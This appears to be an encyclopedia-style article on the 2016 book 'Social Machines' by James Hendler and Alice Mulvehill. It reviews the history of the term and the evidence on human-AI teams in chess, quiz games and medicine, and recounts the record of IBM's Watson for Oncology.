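# "Social Machines" (2016) by James Hendler and Alice Mulvehill

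## The book, its authors and the idea of a social machine

*Social Machines: The Coming Collision of Artificial Intelligence, Social Networking, and Humanity* is a short book about artificial intelligence (AI) by two American researchers, James Hendler and Alice Mulvehill. Apress, a publisher of computing books, released the e-book on 20 September 2016 and the paperback a day later. The book has nine chapters, 174 pages and 51 illustrations, and is meant for general readers and for developers and entrepreneurs with a technical interest. A social machine is a system in which networked people and networked computers together do what neither could do alone. Hendler and Mulvehill argue that computers are becoming active participants in human social life, and that people should learn what AI can and cannot do so they can decide how to use it and where to limit it.

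Hendler, a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, came to the subject through the Web. In 2001 he, Tim Berners-Lee (the Web's inventor) and Ora Lassila published an article in *Scientific American* on the Semantic Web, a project to publish data on the Web in a form that machines can interpret. A program finds only text on an ordinary web page about a chemical, but a Semantic Web publisher gives the chemical a standard name and states its properties in a shared vocabulary, so that a program can combine facts about it from several sites and draw conclusions from them. Hendler had also been chief scientist of an office at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where one of his programmes helped fund the early Semantic Web.

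Mulvehill's field is software that helps people plan. At MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, she specialised in planning and case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. At Raytheon BBN Technologies she led the development of decision-support systems for the Air Force and DARPA, and also worked on AI systems for NASA. A decision-support system presents options and leaves the choice to a person, which is similar to the arrangement the book favours for medicine.

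Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's news release *Social Machines* (2017) described the book as "an independent assessment". Hendler's ties to IBM slightly qualify that description. IBM gave him a faculty research award in 2014, and in 2017 he became Rensselaer's lead in a joint health research centre with the company. IBM's question-answering system, Watson, is the only AI system named in the publisher's description of the book.

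### From Berners-Lee's phrase to the book

The term "social machine" is much older than the Web. In *The Theory and Practice of Social Machines*, Shadbolt, O'Hara and colleagues (2019) found it in the title of an 1846 work by Captain William Allen, who wanted to harness public opinion to promote virtue. They also found that the novelist Norman Mailer used it as an insult in 1968. The present meaning comes from *Weaving the Web*, which Berners-Lee wrote with Mark Fischetti in 1999. Berners-Lee imagined processes on the Web in which "the people do the creative work and the machine does the administration". He expected that anyone would be able to invent new ones and that they would develop fast. Wikipedia, where volunteers write and police the articles while the software stores the pages, became the standard example.

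Ten years later, in *From the Semantic Web to social machines*, Hendler and Berners-Lee (2009) considered Wikipedia, blogs and Facebook to be very early social machines, each working largely in isolation from the rest. They doubted that anyone would produce better ones by designing a single site, because no one set of social rules suits every community. They wanted a technology, built on the Semantic Web, that would let groups of users create, share and alter their own social machines, so that good models would evolve through trial and use.

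Much of the article is about rules. A community depends on expectations about trust, privacy and who may do what with whose information, and the Web had no general way of representing these. Hendler and Berners-Lee give the example of an emergency crew that needs an accident victim's medical records. Getting normal permission may take too long, and treating the victim without the records may be fatal. Their proposed system would let the crew override the controls, warn them that they are breaking the law unless a life is at risk, and log the access.

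A simpler mechanism of the same kind already existed in robots.txt, a file where website owners list the pages they want automatic crawlers to leave alone. The file can't stop a crawler, but the server's logs show which crawlers ignored the request, and the administrator can then block them. Hendler and Berners-Lee wanted to extend this sort of accountability across the Web, but they acknowledged two obstacles. Logics expressive enough for such policies can require impractical amounts of computation. They also handle the Web's many contradictions badly, because ordinary logic allows any conclusion to be derived from a contradiction.

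In this scheme, AI has the modest role of reasoning over data and rules in the background, while people create, argue and decide. The article ends with the hope of moving "from human in the loop to humanity in the loop". A "human in the loop" is a person who checks or steers an automated process.

The idea was slow to spread. A British research programme called SOCIAM had been working on it since 2012, but in *The Rise of 'Social Machines'*, an article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Haynes (2015) still found it arcane and little examined. Researchers had trouble defining the term. In *Social Machines*, a reference chapter with the same title as the book, Smart and Shadbolt observed that people could easily list examples but could not agree on what made them social machines.

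Smart and Shadbolt also thought the 1999 division of labour too strict. People seldom create anything without tools. Someone writing an academic paper, for example, constantly goes back and forth with notes and drafts, and it is hard to say where the creative part stops. They also saw no reason why the machine's share must be administrative. In reCAPTCHA, people do the clerical work: visitors to a website decipher unclear text to prove that they are human, and Google collects the answers for its own purposes. Smart and Shadbolt proposed a looser test, under which people and machines must make complementary contributions to a larger joint process, regardless of which does which part. In the same year as the book, Hendler also co-wrote *Social Machines in Practice* (Hooper, Bailey and colleagues, 2016), a conference paper that treats social machines as problem-solving entities serving several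 groups of stakeholders at once.

A machine that no longer has to be the administrator can be a participant, and Hendler and Mulvehill treat it as one. According to the release from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, people still use their phones, homes and cars mainly to deal with other people, but the "person" at the other end of the connection may now be a computer. The book's *Conclusion* describes computers as moving from "passive information providers" on desktops to active participants in the social sphere. In 2009 Hendler and Berners-Lee were chiefly concerned with how people and organisations would use the data that others had shared. But a computer gathers data simply by taking part in a conversation, and Hendler said on the book's release that people must understand how companies, governments or hostile organisations will use what it learns.

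### The argument in nine chapters

*Social Machines* is about the cognitive side of AI, which Hendler and Mulvehill approach by comparing what people and computers are good at. In its press release, *Will your next doctor be a human being—or a machine?*, Apress (2016) told readers not to expect a book about robots.

Hendler and Mulvehill begin the *Introduction* with the supposed Chinese curse about living in interesting times. They write that the curse is probably apocryphal, but that periods of great change bring both opportunity and upheaval, and that new technology often helps cause them. In the second chapter, *Who Will Be Your Next Doctor?*, they attribute the recent revolution in AI to huge amounts of data, faster machines with more storage, and the collection of information through the Web. They then use a medical scenario to ask whether a doctor, a machine or a combination of the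 two would best diagnose and treat a patient.

In chapter 3, *The Games We Play*, the authors broaden the comparison to the strengths of human cognition and of computers, and the areas in which computers are starting to blur the difference. In chapter 4, on the limits of humans, they credit people with creativity, adaptability and skill at spotting patterns before they have fully formed. But the way people think also keeps them from following one thought through the thousands of alternatives that a computer handles routinely. Human skills also vary from person to person and tend to fade with age.

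Chapter 5, *What Computers Can't Do–Yet*, turns to the limitations of machines. It opens with an old saying, which the authors attribute to Larry Tesler and other early researchers, that AI is whatever computers cannot do yet. They then discuss the many attempts to name a task that "computers will never do", and the "yet" in their title suggests that they doubt such claims. Chapter 6, *Augmenting Human Capabilities with AI*, brings human and machine abilities together, describing how AI can make up for some human limitations in decision-making, physical performance, commerce and dealings with other people.

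Chapter 7 is titled *Social Machines: Embracing the Blur*. "Blur" is the word Hendler and Mulvehill used in chapter 3 for the fading line between human and computer abilities. Chapter 8 covers the social challenges, beginning with the fear that AI systems will go beyond helping humans and dominate the earth. It also cites a 2008 article on information accountability that Hendler wrote with Berners-Lee and others, so the older concern with rules and records carried over into the book. In chapter 9, the authors restate their goal of helping readers understand the human factors and technologies behind rapid and possibly disruptive change.

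Hendler and Mulvehill's case is essentially an argument from comparative advantage. People and computers should work together because each can do things that the other cannot, or cannot do well. The argument is weak because it depends partly on what computers cannot do yet. If they acquire the abilities that chapter 4 reserves for people, much of the reason for the partnership disappears, and Hendler and Mulvehill need another reason to keep a person involved. They offer one for medicine, arguing that doctors must stay involved because doctors understand the physical and psychological needs of individual patients. That difference may last, or it may be another ability that computers do not have yet.

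The book's thesis has two parts. Hendler stated one when the book was released, saying that optimists see reasons for hope in AI, pessimists see reasons for fear, and "the truth lies somewhere in between". Mulvehill stated the other, that people should be well informed about AI rather than afraid of it, so that they can make smart decisions about how to use or limit it.

Hendler's half is a modest claim, because nearly every forecast lies between general bliss and the end of humanity, and a middle position excludes little until its holder says where in the middle it is. Mulvehill's half commits the authors to more. It requires that ordinary people can find out what AI can do, that this knowledge stays true long enough to act on, and that those who have it also have some say in how companies and governments use the technology. The authors had an early warning that such knowledge can go out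 of date. According to Apress, they had to rewrite one chapter twice because computers were overtaking humans at the board game Go.

### The dispute over the term

Three years later Shadbolt, O'Hara, David De Roure and Wendy Hall, who had all worked on or with SOCIAM, rejected the book's use of the term "social machine". They write that they do not follow Hendler and Mulvehill in including AI machines able to enter what was traditionally "the social space of humans only". They say such machines may be able to negotiate social situations but "aren't socially constituted".

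Their opening example of a social machine is Ushahidi, a website that mapped witnesses' reports and photographs of the violence that followed Kenya's disputed 2007 election. A blogger suggested the idea, and the site was running within days. People sent in what they had seen by email and text message. Each witness saw only part of what was happening, and without their reports the map would have been empty. A chatbot, by contrast, can converse with one person without any community around it.

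Shadbolt and colleagues write that it may not matter whether a person or a computer performs a given function inside a social machine. A social machine need not involve computers at all, since they are willing to count the *Oxford English Dictionary* as it was in 1857, when its makers began to rely on volunteers for examples of how people used words. They care about communication between people, and they rank social machines by how much of it there is. Systems like reCAPTCHA, whose contributors may not know that they are contributing, rank lowest. Crowdsourcing projects rank higher, because people know that they are taking part in something social, though they need not deal with one another. Systems such as Wikipedia, which cannot work unless the participants engage with each other, rank highest. Shadbolt and colleagues would leave the lowest group to other methods of study.

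Shadbolt and colleagues had a partly practical reason for their definition. They were developing tools for investigating and building social machines, so they limited the term to systems where those tools would be useful, namely those with rich communication between people and behaviour that consists largely of human interaction. To that extent, the disagreement is about what the term should mean. Shadbolt and colleagues even cite Hendler and Mulvehill for one of their examples, a form of online chess in which players may consult computers and other people. The teams have grown so large that a game can be a match between two social machines.

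On the narrow definition of "social machine", a person talking to a digital assistant falls outside the subject, though Hendler and Mulvehill thought people needed to understand just this sort of encounter. The wide definition covers both Wikipedia, which thousands of volunteers write, and a program that answers questions in a kitchen. Wikipedia shows that people can do remarkable things together when software keeps the records, but it provides very little evidence about how good a partner the software would be. Using the same term for both makes it easy to treat Wikipedia's success as evidence for the program.

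Later work in sociology is closer in substance to Hendler and Mulvehill. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) counts bots, algorithms and humanoid robots as machines that show goal-oriented behaviour, much as humans do. In *Intelligent Machines Are Social Actors*, Tsvetkova argues that chatbots, AI agents and self-driving vehicles act in social space and affect what happens to teams, groups and communities, so social scientists should study them alongside people. Tsvetkova calls them "social actors", so "social machine" can still refer to the larger system that people and computers form.

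## What contests and experiments show about people and machines working together

In chapter 2 of *Social Machines*, Hendler and Mulvehill ask whether a doctor, a machine or both together would do best, a question researchers can test. According to Apress's summary, they favour having a computer search the scientific literature for a rare disease while the doctor stays involved. To find out whether this works, researchers need to know how well the doctor and the machine each do alone and how well they do together. The team has to beat the better of the two, because otherwise that one might as well work alone.

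The famous contests between people and computers show what each side was good at when the book came out, but not how well the two work together, because nobody entered a team that combined them.

### How Watson answered a clue

*Jeopardy!* is an American quiz show in which a host reads clues and the first contestant to press a buzzer gets to answer. A wrong answer loses as much money as a right one wins, so contestants need to judge how sure they are. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, explained how IBM's system made this judgment. One of their examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974".

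Watson began by analysing the clue's grammar and looking for a word that gave the type of answer, such as "country" or "film". In this clue, the only such word was "he". Watson had no access to the web during play, so it searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts. It drew several hundred candidate answers from the results, because it could not later recover an answer missing from the list. A quick test then reduced the list to about 100.

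For each remaining candidate answer, Watson searched again for passages that contained both the candidate and the terms of the clue. More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence. One passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A scorer that counted shared words and another that looked for matching sequences of words each gave Ford and Nixon almost the same score. But another scorer compared the grammatical structure of the clue and the passage. The answer had to be the person who received the pardon, who in the passage is Nixon. Other scorers checked dates and places. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, and chose Cervantes.

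Finally, Watson merged different names for the same answer, such as "Honest Abe" and Abraham Lincoln, and combined all the scores into one estimate of confidence. It had learned how to weight the scores from old clues with known answers. If the confidence was high enough, it pressed the buzzer. The whole process took two hours on a single processor, so IBM spread the work over 2,500 processor cores, which cut the time to between three and five seconds.

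Watson, a project led by Ferrucci (2013), beat two champions on 14 January 2011. It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. The match was a small sample, and IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues that relied on pictures or sound. The laboratory tests are better evidence. Ferrucci and colleagues tested Watson on more than 2,000 unseen clues and found that it was right about 85% of the time when it answered the 70% of clues for which its confidence score was highest. Past winners of the show had typically been right 85% to 95% of the time, on the 40% to 50% of clues where they beat their rivals to the buzzer.

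*Watson*, a set of lecture slides by Hendler from 2014, attributes the computer's win to a large memory and clever ways of finding the relevant text in it. Watson made very little use of deep formal representations of what texts mean or complex statistical models based on millions of texts, though many researchers had assumed that a computer would need one or the other to handle language this well. Hendler took its success as evidence that intelligence depends on the ability to find what is relevant in a large memory, and Jennings thought his own brain did "more or less the same thing". Still, Hendler rated Watson poorly as a complete model of thinking, since it couldn't hold a conversation, had no concept of self and did no deeper reasoning.

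Systems built with the statistical approach that Watson mostly avoided have since surpassed it. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, are statistical models of enormous amounts of text, and they converse easily. Watson's design was therefore responsible for some of what seemed in 2014 to be limits of machines in general.

### Chess, Go and human memory

*Cognitive Gameplaying* (Ellis, 2016), a thesis that Hendler supervised, describes how computers usually play chess. The program builds a tree of possible moves and replies, scores the positions and picks the move that leads to the best score. This method exploits the trouble that people have, according to chapter 4, in keeping track of many alternatives.

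In 1996 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, an essay for The New York Review of Books, that IBM doubled the machine's processing power for the rematch. He lost that match 3½–2½ in 1997.

Go was harder for computers because each turn offers far more possible moves, and strong players rely heavily on recognising patterns. Google's AlphaGo used neural networks, trained on human games and then on games against itself, to pick the moves worth examining. In March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1, as Feenberg (2016) recounts in *Rational Play?* This advance made Hendler and Mulvehill rewrite a chapter twice. It also weakened their division of labour between people and machines, because AlphaGo won at a game where pattern recognition was supposed to give people an advantage.

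People also remember things that never happened, a weakness that a better search method would not fix. Chapter 4 cites two 1998 papers on memory errors by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, one of them written with Ira Hyman. In Loftus's best-known experiment, published with Jacqueline Pickrell in 1995, 24 adults read four short stories about their own childhoods. Relatives had supplied three true stories, and the researchers had made up the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five. Seven of the 24 said they remembered the invented event at least in part, and six still did in later interviews. Overall, participants remembered 68% of the true events. The sample was tiny, but in 2023 Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 123 people, and 35% of them reported a false memory.

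This is a good reason to let a computer keep the patient's records. It has little bearing on who should make the diagnosis.

### The chess centaurs

The book's best evidence for teams comes from chess "centaurs", which pair people with computers. According to Apress, they "have outperformed the best humans and the best computers". This is the right comparison for testing whether people and machines do better together than apart, and the claim was roughly true for several years.

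In 1998 Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a single player consults a chess program (an "engine"). *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) distinguishes it from the later "freestyle" format, in which a team may use any number of engines and people. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first big freestyle tournament that year. In the final they beat a grandmaster, who had a strong colleague and his own computers, 2½–1½. Cramton was rated 1685 and Stephen 1398, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters in the field. They used three ordinary computers and four commercial engines. Some people suspected that Kasparov had secretly helped them, which he denied.

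There were eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008. At one, ChessBase counted about 30 engines playing on their own, none of which reached the final. At the sixth, a copy of the engine Rybka running on 32 processors did better than the human entrants in the qualifying rounds. But a centaur team won the final, as Nickel reported in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, and three more centaurs finished half a point behind. The winning team's leader, Vasik Rajlich, had written Rybka. The team's win, like the amateurs' victory, suggests that knowing how to use an engine mattered at least as much as being good at chess.

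Evidence from the moves themselves is more mixed. The University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 freestyle performances with about as many by computers playing alone in the same years, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. Stockfish rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players did, so some of those "errors" may have been good moves that it misjudged.

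By 2014 the advantage was small. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported on a tournament he was directing, where the 30 entrants could choose before each round whether to play as centaurs or leave the game to an engine. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led engines by 53½ points to 42½, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. Two equally strong sides would end up at least this far apart about one time in ten. The centaurs also had White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games, and 20 of their 24 wins came with White. They only broke even against a private engine running on especially powerful hardware.

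Nickel thought that people still helped by choosing openings, comparing engines whose evaluations differed and picking between moves that an engine rated equally. They also lost time and made mistakes. In one game Erdogan Günes trusted his engines, which rated the position as drawn, and missed a winning queen check. His opponent saw it because he was running a different engine. Some centaurs also had several computers, so it is hard to say how much of their lead came from the person.

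Chess engines have improved a great deal since. TechSpot puts the current Stockfish at a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best player in history. Under the standard formula, a player rated 800 points lower should expect to score about one point in a hundred games, though people and engines are rated in separate pools. The last place for centaurs, or human-engine teams, is correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days over a move. Even there, people disagree about how much the human contributes. In a 2023 forum thread, *Can the world correspondence champion beat Stockfish*, one contributor wrote that all top-level games now end in draws, while another quoted the reigning champion, Jon Edwards, as saying that human guidance is still the key to success. If every top game is a draw, that guidance no longer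 helps players win at that level, although it might still help them avoid losing.

### Why a strong partner is hard to help

An experiment with simulated players helps explain what happened to the centaurs. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) paired Maia, a program trained to play like a fairly strong human amateur, with Leela, which had learned chess entirely by playing against itself. The team played any move the two agreed on, and a "manager" chose between their moves when they disagreed. A team had "synergy" if it scored better than its stronger member did alone.

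The researchers first set Leela to about Maia's strength and had them play 1,000 games against Stockfish. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, the results per game were:

| Who chose the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, with a strong chess engine as manager | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Team, with a manager trained only to tell which partner to trust | 0.54 |
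| Team, with an "oracle" that could simulate how the game would continue | 0.80 |

The trained manager did better than the chess expert, even though it was given only the position and not the two suggested moves. The expert evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but its weaker teammates would be playing, so knowing them helped more than knowing chess.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then made Leela stronger and left Maia as it was. The team still gained a little when the gap between them was moderate, but with larger gaps neither the expert nor the trained manager gained anything. The oracle did, so the weaker player could still help, but only in a few important positions that no realistic manager could identify. No humans took part in the experiment, and real centaurs can do things that Maia can't, such as running a second engine. But anyone who works with a much better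 machine also needs to know when to overrule it, and those occasions become rarer and harder to spot as the machine improves.

People can also benefit from a machine without teaming up with it during a game. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* describes how players learn from an engine ideas that are missing from recorded human games, then use them when playing alone. Professionals now mostly use engines this way, as an indispensable part of their preparation, though the rules forbid using them during play.

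### Controlled studies of people and AI

The broadest test of the book's idea is a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. They pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), though it did much better than people alone. A company that compares its staff with and without AI will therefore often find an improvement, and may never notice that the AI would have done better alone.

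The results that make up the average follow a pattern much like the one in simulated chess. Adding the AI usually helped when people were better at the task, but adding a person usually hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on classifying bird pictures, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. Combinations also did better at creating things than at making decisions, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks. Almost all of the experiments were done before language models were widely used.

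Randomised trials with doctors are relevant to chapter 2. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues gave 92 doctors five written cases and asked how they would manage each patient. Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, along with their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Graders scored the answers against a list that experts had written. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it.

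A 2024 trial by many of the same researchers, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested diagnosis and found less benefit from pairing doctors with a machine. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so on those cases the answer to the book's question was the machine alone. But the researchers wrote the prompts for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had to work out for themselves how to use it, so some of the gap may reflect the doctors' lack of training.

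Such trials also can't show much about ordinary practice. Whoever writes a case has already chosen which symptoms and test results to include. A doctor in a clinic has to find them by examining and questioning a patient who may be frightened, confused or wrong about what happened. A written case therefore leaves out much of the work that Hendler and Mulvehill wanted to reserve for doctors. The scores also measure how well an answer matches a marking scheme, not whether patients recover. And an hour with a new tool is too short to show whether doctors will check it less carefully after a year, or lose skills they no longer use. The trials are therefore poor evidence that a hospital could do without doctors, though they are good evidence that giving a doctor a capable model doesn't automatically produce a capable team.

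### What computers can't do, ten years on

If machines are going to be the stronger partner at more and more tasks, the case for human-machine teams depends on what machines still get wrong. Hendler and Mulvehill were wary of listing tasks that computers would never do, and Hendler's own field had given them reason to be. In 2006, the journal *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published Hendler's editorial *Computers Play Chess; Humans Play Go*. Eleven years later, it published *Computers Play Chess, Computers Play Go…Humans Play Dungeons & Dragons* (2017).

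A recent test suggests that machines are now limited less by particular tasks than by inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people would find easy. One task is to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers tried them on 18 models.

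The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Given several tries, they could solve at least one question in every family. But their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all variants in a family. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these than with text. The researchers built each family from a question that at least one model had got wrong, so the scores overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

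This leaves people something to contribute, since they can see the steam on a coffee mug, but it is an awkward basis for a team. A person checking a machine that is right 97 times in 100 has to stay alert through long runs of correct answers to catch three mistakes, which won't necessarily come where the task looks hard.

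## Watson in hospitals, digital assistants and social networks in practice

Evidence about a product used in a hospital or on a phone is harder to interpret than results from a contest or a trial, because the product has neither a contest's fixed rules nor a trial's marking scheme. However, this evidence is closer to the book's subject.

### Watson in cancer care

In medicine, Hendler and Mulvehill want computers to search the scientific literature while doctors make the decisions, and Watson was the obvious candidate to do the searching. According to the publisher, they explain how systems like Watson draw on carefully produced sources, such as Wikipedia and journal articles, and on large data collections.

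David Ferrucci, who had led the Watson project, was wary of promising customers too much. Lohr (2021) reports in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* that Ferrucci warned colleagues that Watson identified word patterns to predict the answers in a trivia game, and might well fail a second-grade reading test. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, suggested starting with something narrow, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. "I was told I didn't understand," Kohn said, and IBM started with cancer treatment instead.

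Its main product, Watson for Oncology, sorted a patient's possible treatments into green (recommended), orange (worth considering) and red (not recommended). *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (Ross and Swetlitz, 2017), an article from the medical news site STAT that Scientific American republished, found that every recommendation came from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, who told the system how to treat patients with particular characteristics. The article also found that the system did not discover "even new approaches" to cancer care in large amounts of data, as an IBM sales representative said it could.

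STAT observed three of these doctors and five IBM engineers preparing the system for bladder cancer. They discussed what to recommend when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and there was little evidence for the alternatives, but the doctors still had to give each option a colour. They would later add real cases from their hospital, but these would train Watson only on which treatments the doctors preferred, not on which patients lived longer.

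Watson searched the medical literature only for studies to support a recommendation it had derived from its training, so it could cite studies that didn't fit the patient. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes asked about a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Watson would recommend a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug that Kang normally used only when the cancer had spread there, and cite a study of patients with that more advanced cancer. It couldn't explain the choice, so Kang couldn't tell whether it reflected expert judgment or a mistake.

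How much a hospital gained from Watson depended on what its doctors already knew. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week entering patients' details. For a 73-year-old with lung cancer, Watson proposed a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen. One of them said that the accompanying articles made him more confident in the choice but that he learned nothing new from them. A hospital in Thailand adapted the system to local treatments, and its doctors then saw little point in having Watson repeat their own practice.

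The adapted version was much more useful at a hospital in Mongolia's capital that had no cancer specialists. The doctors there almost always followed Watson's suggestions. At Manipal Hospitals in India, a board of 20 doctors had time to discuss only about one case in six. A surgeon there said Watson matched the board's decisions for the vast majority of patients, in seconds.

### What the agreement studies measured

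Most of the published research on Watson for Oncology measures how often it agreed with doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea. Seven of them gave full results, for 1,738 patients. Watson rated the doctors' chosen treatment green (recommended) in 55% of these cases, orange (for consideration) in 29% and red (not recommended) in 10%, and did not offer it in the other 6%. The agreement rate is 84% if orange counts as agreement and 55% if it doesn't.

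*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson for Oncology and found that its agreement with doctors varied widely. In one Chinese study, it agreed with the doctors on 23 of 24 patients with ovarian cancer but on only 5 of 42 with stomach cancer. Some disagreements arose because the patient was old or frail, others because a drug was not yet available in China or not covered by insurance.

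The clearest example of the insurance problem comes from South Korea. After health insurance there began to cover biologic drugs for colorectal cancer, doctors widely adopted them, but Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy. Agreement between the doctors and Watson on patients whose cancer had spread fell from 64% to 20%. Doctors at the Danish hospital that Ross and Swetlitz describe agreed with Watson in only about a third of cases and decided not to buy it. They thought it gave too much weight to American studies.

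High agreement with doctors shows at most that Watson could reproduce what they already did. A few studies also found that patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived longer. In one study of stomach cancer, they survived for an average of 30.0 months, against 16.4 for the others. But these patients were not randomly assigned to treatments. Wu and colleagues point out that in one of the colorectal studies, patients with advanced cancer were both less likely to receive a treatment that Watson favoured and more likely to die early. That could produce a difference in survival even if following Watson's advice had no effect.

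An American study in the same review is more informative because it looked at whether Watson's advice changed what doctors would do. Breast cancer specialists agreed with Watson 80.8% of the time, whether or not they saw its recommendations. Cancer doctors with other specialties agreed 62.5% of the time without seeing the recommendations and 87.9% of the time when they saw them. That is higher than the breast cancer specialists' rate, so the other doctors were probably following Watson in some cases where a breast cancer specialist would have overruled it.

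### Unsafe advice and the end of Watson Health

In 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) gives an example in which Watson recommended that a patient with severe bleeding take a drug that could cause a fatal haemorrhage. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the documents attributed these recommendations to IBM's engineers and Memorial Sloan Kettering, who had trained the system on a few hypothetical cases and the advice of a few specialists.

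IBM called the report neither accurate nor timely, and said that 230 hospitals were using its cancer and genomics products. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, adds that no patient was harmed. Doctors may have caught the errors, which would be reassuring, or the errors may have come up only in tests.

The most expensive failure was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Lohr reports that the hospital spent four years and $62 million on a bedside adviser that would read patients' records and recommend treatments. Watson had trouble with the acronyms and shorthand in doctors' notes, and it lost access to patient data when the hospital switched to a new records system. The project ended in 2016, the year *Social Machines* came out.

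By 2021 IBM had shelved Watson for Oncology as well. In January 2022 it agreed to sell its health data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, reportedly for more than $1 billion. The deal left out the core Watson technology (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). Francisco Partners completed the purchase that June and named the new company Merative (Francisco Partners, 2022). IBM had spent more than $4 billion buying companies that held medical data, billing records and images on hundreds of millions of patients.

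This history is only weak evidence against Hendler and Mulvehill's hopes for medicine, because Watson for Oncology did not do the job they had in mind. A project at the University of North Carolina came closer. Watson scanned many thousands of research papers and linked the gene mutations they mentioned to a patient's genetic profile, and it sometimes pointed to treatments that the doctors might have missed. IBM turned this work into Watson for Genomics, but discontinued the product at the end of 2020. According to Lohr, it was not useful or flexible enough to succeed commercially.

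Hendler and Mulvehill's insistence on keeping doctors involved looks better. Kang could reject the taxane, and the Danish oncologists could decline to use the system at all. But the doctors in Mongolia were involved too, and they had little basis for disagreeing with Watson. Hospitals like theirs had the most to gain from Watson, but nobody there was in a good position to check it.

Those patients may still have been better off, since a generalist with advice from Memorial Sloan Kettering probably does better than one without it. But when Ross and Swetlitz investigated, IBM had not run a clinical trial to find out, and in 2026 Wu and colleagues were still calling for larger studies of how such systems affect patients. Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, told STAT that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes either. The comparison is poor because everyone agrees on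 what a parachute should do, whereas cancer specialists in New York and Copenhagen disagreed about the treatment.

### Digital assistants and the data they gather

IBM kept the Watson technology and sold a business built around data. Data was also Hendler's main concern about digital assistants. The book's press release describes tools such as Siri and Alexa as "increasingly useful, and increasingly knowledgeable about us". Usefulness and knowledge usually go together, because an assistant with data on someone's appointments, contacts and habits can do more for that person.

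*Understanding Human-Machine Networks* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2015) describes services that collect data from people who simply use them, or even just turn them on. These services record users' characteristics, behaviour and interactions with others, and often use the results to recommend products or people they might know. A chatbot can collect more. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice on a divorce may describe the whole marriage, while an online shop records that a customer bought a book about divorce.

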